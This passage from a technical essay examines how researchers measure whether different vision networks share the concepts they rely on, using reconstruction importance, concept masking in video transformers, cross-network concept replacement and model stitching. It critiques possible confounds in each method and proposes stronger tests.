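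Mahner and colleagues use reconstruction importance, which measures how much the explained share of variance in a network's similarity table falls when one of the 50 dimensions is removed. In the earlier example, two dogs on lawns had a similarity of 0.84, of which 0.72 came from the "dog" dimension and 0.12 from "green". Without "green", the rebuilt similarity would be only 0.72. The importance of "green" is the share of variance lost through all such errors across the table.

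The two studies also differ in nearly everything else:

| | Thasarathan and colleagues | Mahner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 3 | 162 |
| Layer | last, one code per patch | second-to-last, one set of activations per image |
| Concepts | 6,144 entries, trained on all networks jointly | 50 non-negative dimensions for each network, found separately |
| Universality | how often an entry fires in all networks at once | average match with the other networks, corrected for chance |
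| Importance | energy | loss of explained variance in the similarity table |

So the results don't strictly contradict each other. Joint training probably accounts for part of the difference, because it favours concepts that help reconstruct all three networks' activations, whereas extracting each network's dimensions separately has no such preference. The range of importance may also matter. A dictionary of 6,144 entries has room for very minor concepts, but 50 dimensions have to cover a whole network, so most of them are probably fairly important. If importance varies little among them, a correlation with it is harder to detect.

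### Common concepts can look both important and shared

The correlation of 0.89 is itself also open to doubt. Thasarathan and colleagues plot energy against "co-fire frequency", which appears to be a count, since they set a cut-off at 1,000 co-fires. If it is a count, both quantities rise with how often an entry fires, which could explain some of the correlation. This concern is an inference from the definitions, and neither paper reports it as a finding.

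Suppose every entry has an activation of 1 when it fires and a vector of length 1. An entry that fires on a share p of patches then has an average activation of p and an energy of p². One that fires on 10% of patches has an energy of 0.01, and one that fires on 1% has an energy of 0.0001. Suppose also that half of each entry's firings occur in all three networks. Over a million patches, the common entry has 50,000 co-fires and the rare one 5,000. The common entry scores higher on both energy and co-firing, although the networks share the two entries equally. In a dictionary of such entries, energy and co-firing would be strongly correlated.

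The co-fire count can also rank entries in the wrong order. If only a fifth of the common entry's 100,000 firings were shared across the networks, and all of the rare entry's 10,000 were, the common entry would still rank higher, with 20,000 co-fires to the rare entry's 10,000.

To see how strong the effect could be, let firing rates and co-fire proportions vary independently across entries. If the logarithms of the firing rates have standard deviation a, and those of the proportions have standard deviation b, then the logarithms of energy and of the co-fire count correlate at

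a ÷ √(a² + b²)

When a is twice b, the correlation is 0.89. The match with the reported figure is a coincidence, and Thasarathan and colleagues may not have used logarithms. But the calculation shows that a correlation this high is possible even when importance is unrelated to how consistently networks share a concept.

A second reason energy undervalues rare concepts is that it averages the activations before squaring. An entry that fires with strength 1 on 10% of patches and one that fires with strength 10 on 1% both have an average activation of 0.1, so they have the same energy. But the rarer entry adds ten times as much to the mean squared size of the rebuilt activations.

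Firing rate can't be the whole explanation. The co-fire proportion divides by the number of firings, yet it was also well above average for the entries with the most energy. Chance overlap is too small to produce this, even for entries that fire often. So the high-energy entries in this dictionary are probably shared more consistently than the rest. Comparing energy with the co-fire proportion among entries that fire about equally often would give a better estimate.

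### Rebuilding activations and changing the answer

Even a sound correlation between universality and either measure wouldn't show that networks use the concepts they share. Both measures assess how well a concept helps describe activations, but much of the information in those activations may not affect what the later layers compute.

In a hypothetical layer, a lawn direction accounts for 90% of the variance, a fur direction for 9% and a dog-face direction for 1%. The next layer computes the "dog" score only from the face and fur directions, so removing the lawn direction would ruin the reconstruction without changing any labels. If the dog-face direction were removed instead, 99% of the variance would remain, but the network might misclassify many dogs as wolves.

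A claim that a network relies on a concept also has to specify which output the concept affects. A network trained on labels produces a score for each label, but DINOv2 was trained without labels and has no such scores. To test whether DINOv2 uses its dog-face concept, a researcher first has to choose a task, such as image classification with a classifier trained on its last layer, and the answer may differ between tasks.

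Researchers have tested whether networks rely on the concepts they share by masking concepts, replacing one network's concept with another network's estimate of it, and joining parts of two networks.

### Masking concepts in video networks

Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, ranked concepts by their effect on the model's output before looking for shared ones. Video transformers cut a clip into patches of space and time. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to combine information from different patches.

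Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD) examined each head's activations on 30 videos. It divided every video into about a dozen connected regions with similar activations, so one region might follow a cup through several frames. It then averaged the activations within each region and grouped similar regions from different videos into concepts. The concepts don't need to be named in advance, but some can be checked. TCOW, one of the networks, learned to track objects that disappear behind or inside others. Its best concept for containers overlapped the true containers by 73.8%, close to the 78.2% that TCOW's own trained output achieved.

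The simplest way to rank concepts is to mask one, by setting the head's activations in its regions to zero, and see how much worse the network performs. In transformers this has little effect, because other heads can often compensate. Kowal and colleagues therefore masked many randomly chosen concepts at once, in all layers and heads, and repeated this at least 4,000 times. With K random sets, the importance of concept i is

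s_i = (1/K) × Σ (performance without masking − performance with the set masked)

where the sum covers only the sets that include i.

Suppose two heads both track a cup, and the network answers correctly as long as one of them is intact. Masking either head alone doesn't change the answer, so both look useless. If each concept has a 50% chance of being in a masked set, a quarter of the sets include both heads' cup concepts, and each of these concepts scores 0.25. A concept that does nothing is in half of those sets by chance, so it scores 0.125. The scores can therefore help rank concepts, but a positive score doesn't show that a concept matters.

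There is good evidence that the ranking reflects the output. Kowal and colleagues tested the network VideoMAE on recognising actions. They used the same method to rank its heads for six actions in which something spills or overflows. Removing the least important third of the heads raised accuracy on new videos from 37.1% to 41.4%, and removing the least important half left it at 37.8%.

To find shared concepts, they compared TCOW, two versions of VideoMAE (one trained on labelled actions, one without labels) and InternVideo, which learned from videos and images with text. For a group of four concepts, one from each network, the score is

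R = area that all four concepts mark ÷ area that at least one marks

The researchers considered only the most important 15% of concepts in each network and kept groups of four that scored above 0.15. The 40 remaining groups had an average score of 17.1 (apparently a percentage), compared with 0.6 for all possible groups.

The cut-off guaranteed an average above 15, which makes the difference between 17.1 and 0.6 less impressive. There are also many ways to pick one concept from each of four networks, so some groups will overlap by chance, especially if their concepts just mark the middle of the frame. Matching concepts across mismatched videos would show how many groups to expect by chance.

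The content of the shared concepts is more persuasive. In early layers, all the networks divided the video by position in space and time. In middle layers, they tracked individual objects, and all except TCOW, which was trained on synthetic videos, had concepts that followed hands. In deep layers, three of the networks, including the VideoMAE trained without labels, picked out a container before an object fell into it. InternVideo was the exception, perhaps because it was trained mainly on still images.

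The matches are evidence that similar concepts are present in all four networks and that each one ranks high in importance to its own network's output. They can't show that shared concepts matter more than unshared ones, because Kowal and colleagues discarded the least important 85% of concepts before matching. Matching all the concepts would be more informative, because it would allow a comparison of how often the important and unimportant ones have counterparts.

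The matches also don't show that a concept plays the same role in each network. Kowal and colleagues mostly measured importance by the loss each network was trained on, so a concept might matter for tracking in one network and for filling in hidden patches in another. The masking is imprecise too, because setting a region to zero removes everything the head represents there, including information unrelated to the concept.

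### Replacing a concept with another network's estimate

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, did include unshared concepts. They compared two networks at a time, mostly on ImageNet photographs. For each label, they cut the images into patches and split a network's last-layer activations into ten concepts:

A ≈ U W

Each row of W is a concept's direction, and each column of U lists how strongly one concept is present in each patch. A sparse linear regression is then trained to predict each column of U from the other network's activations. A concept's similarity is the correlation between its predicted and actual values on new images.

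Researchers first tested the method on a difference they had created themselves. They trained one network on bird photographs in which a pink square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, a kind of duck. For the other network, the square appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it did not help identify the bird. The first network had a concept for the square, but when the second network's activations were used to predict that concept, the similarity was about zero. Similarity remained high for two other eider concepts, the bird's black and white pattern and water. The method therefore found the concept that only the first network had learned to use.

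Kondapaneni and colleagues measured each concept's importance by estimating its contribution to the network's decision. Their method, concept integrated gradients, averages the output's sensitivity to the concept as the concept values rise from zero to their actual level. Unlike energy, this measure accounts for how the final classifier uses the concept.

In every pair of networks, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. The pairs with residual networks also had a tail of concepts with low similarity and low importance, which fits the view that networks share their important concepts. But in three of the four pairs, several concepts were fairly important to one network even though the other predicted them only moderately well or badly. Kondapaneni and colleagues present these results mainly as plots and don't report a correlation that could be compared with 0.89 or 0.01.

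One unshared concept in a ResNet-50 responded to hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from a small vision transformer were too high for weight plates and gym equipment, and too low for pictures with people in them. The ResNet-50 couldn't reproduce the transformer's concept for mixed fruit that included strawberries, and this concept meaningfully affected the transformer's output. Networks can evidently rely on concepts that another accurate network lacks, or at least doesn't represent in a form that a sparse linear regression can recover.

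Kondapaneni and colleagues intervened only in the replacement test, where they replaced one concept's column in U at a time with the values predicted from the other network. They then rebuilt the activations and ran the first network's classifier on them. For comparison, they did the same with values predicted from the first network's own activations, which removes the error due to the regression itself.

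In the photograph of a dog on a lawn, dog face added 4.0 to a "dog" score of 7.8, while "wolf" scored 6.5. Suppose network B's estimate of the dog-face value is half the true value, and that neither dog face nor fur affects the "wolf" score. Replacing the true value with this estimate lowers the "dog" score to 5.8 and changes the label. If B's estimate were instead half the true value for fur, which added 2.0, the "dog" score would drop to 6.8 and the label would stay the same.

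The less similar a concept was, the more replacing it changed the rebuilt activations. Label scores followed the same pattern for important concepts but didn't change at all for unimportant ones. This is the same gap between reconstruction and use as in the lawn example, but in trained networks. Changes in the final answer depended on both similarity and importance.

A high similarity doesn't guarantee that a replacement is harmless, either. Kondapaneni and colleagues fine-tuned two networks, DINO and MAE, on bird photographs. The networks' concepts had an average similarity of 0.80, high compared with other pairs of networks. Yet small losses of similarity changed their outputs about as much as larger losses did in the other pairs. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to the bird photographs or to the networks' earlier training.

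Two networks also looked less alike when each label was described with more concepts. Going from 10 to 20 concepts per label disproportionately increased the number of dissimilar ones.

The test gives good evidence that a concept affects the output of the network it came from, and that the other network contains enough information to estimate it. It doesn't show that the other network uses the concept, because the test changes nothing in that network. The regression could estimate "dog face" from directions for fur and round outlines, just as the encoder of a joint dictionary could.

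### Joining parts of two networks

Model stitching tests whole layers. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2015), the early layers of one network feed into the later layers of another through a small trained "stitching layer". *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) developed this into a broader comparison of networks.

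To stitch B into A, one keeps B's layers up to some depth and A's layers above it, and freezes both. Training adjusts only the layer between them, with the aim of getting the labels right. For convolutional networks, this layer replaces the activations at each position with weighted sums of the activations at the same position. The result is

stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of A

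If network A is wrong on 20% of images and the stitched network on 23%, the stitching penalty is 3 percentage points. The stitching layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched untrained early layers into a trained network and got high penalties, especially when they joined the networks at a deep layer.

Trained networks fitted together well. The penalty was at most about 3 points for networks that differed only in their random initialization, and at most about 5 when one network had learned from labels and the other without them. Early layers from a network with more training data, longer training or wider layers could even improve a weaker network. CKA values were much less consistent, ranging from 0.35 to 0.9 for networks trained with and without labels.

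Bansal and colleagues attribute this difference to activations that later layers don't need. Appending 1,000 random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching layer can discard them. In this respect, stitching is a better test of what a network uses than any similarity score, because it counts only differences that affect the task.

But a low penalty doesn't show that the two networks use the same concepts. If A recognises dogs by the face and B by the fur, the stitching layer can learn to map B's fur signal to A's dog-face signal. The penalty on ordinary photographs would be close to zero, and only pictures like the shaved dog or the fur rug would reveal the substitution.

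This problem is likely to be worse near the output. If B's activations separate dogs from wolves, the stitching layer only needs to map B's dog activations to ones that A's last layers label as a dog. Any two accurate classifiers might pass such a test. Comparing against an untrained network doesn't rule this out, because an untrained network's activations separate the labels poorly.

Stitching therefore shows that one network's layer contains what another network's later layers need for a particular task, in a form that a simple map can extract. This is evidence about what the whole layer can do, and it doesn't establish that both networks contain any particular concept, let alone use it in the same way. Testing the stitched networks on pictures chosen to separate face from fur would make the evidence about concepts much stronger.

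### Testing for the same part in both networks

A concept can count as important and shared under the masking and replacement tests yet play a different part in each network. In a variation on the pink square example, suppose the square marks eiders in A's training photographs and gulls in B's. Both networks would learn to detect the square, and removing it would change the answers of both. Each network's activations would also predict the other's square concept well. The square would therefore pass both tests, even though it counts in favour of "eider" in A and "gull" in B.

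To test whether two networks, A and B, both rely on a concept they share, a researcher could remove it from each and compare how the label scores change on the same photographs. For dog faces, the researcher would measure how much the "dog" score drops for each photograph. If the photographs with the largest drops in A also had the largest drops in B, the concept would probably play the same role in both. If the scores dropped only in A, B might have the concept without using it, or it might have a backup, as in the example of the two heads that track a cup. To check for a backup, the researcher would have to remove groups of concepts as well as single ones.

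Removing shared concepts to test whether a network relies on them requires two controls. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much damage any removal does. Removing model-specific concepts that fire as often as the shared ones would show whether shared concepts matter more for some reason other than being common.

Transferring a concept from one network to another would be a harder test. The Rosetta Neurons edits changed the pictures a generator produced but didn't test the matched neurons in the recognition networks. A researcher could take the dog-face activation that A produces for one photograph, translate it into B's matching direction, and add it to B's activations for an empty lawn. The translation would have to be fixed in advance, using other images and no labels, because otherwise it could learn to produce the right answer, as a stitching layer can. If B's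 "dog" score then rose about as much as A's does when the same concept is added to A, that would be strong evidence that the two networks use the concept in the same way.
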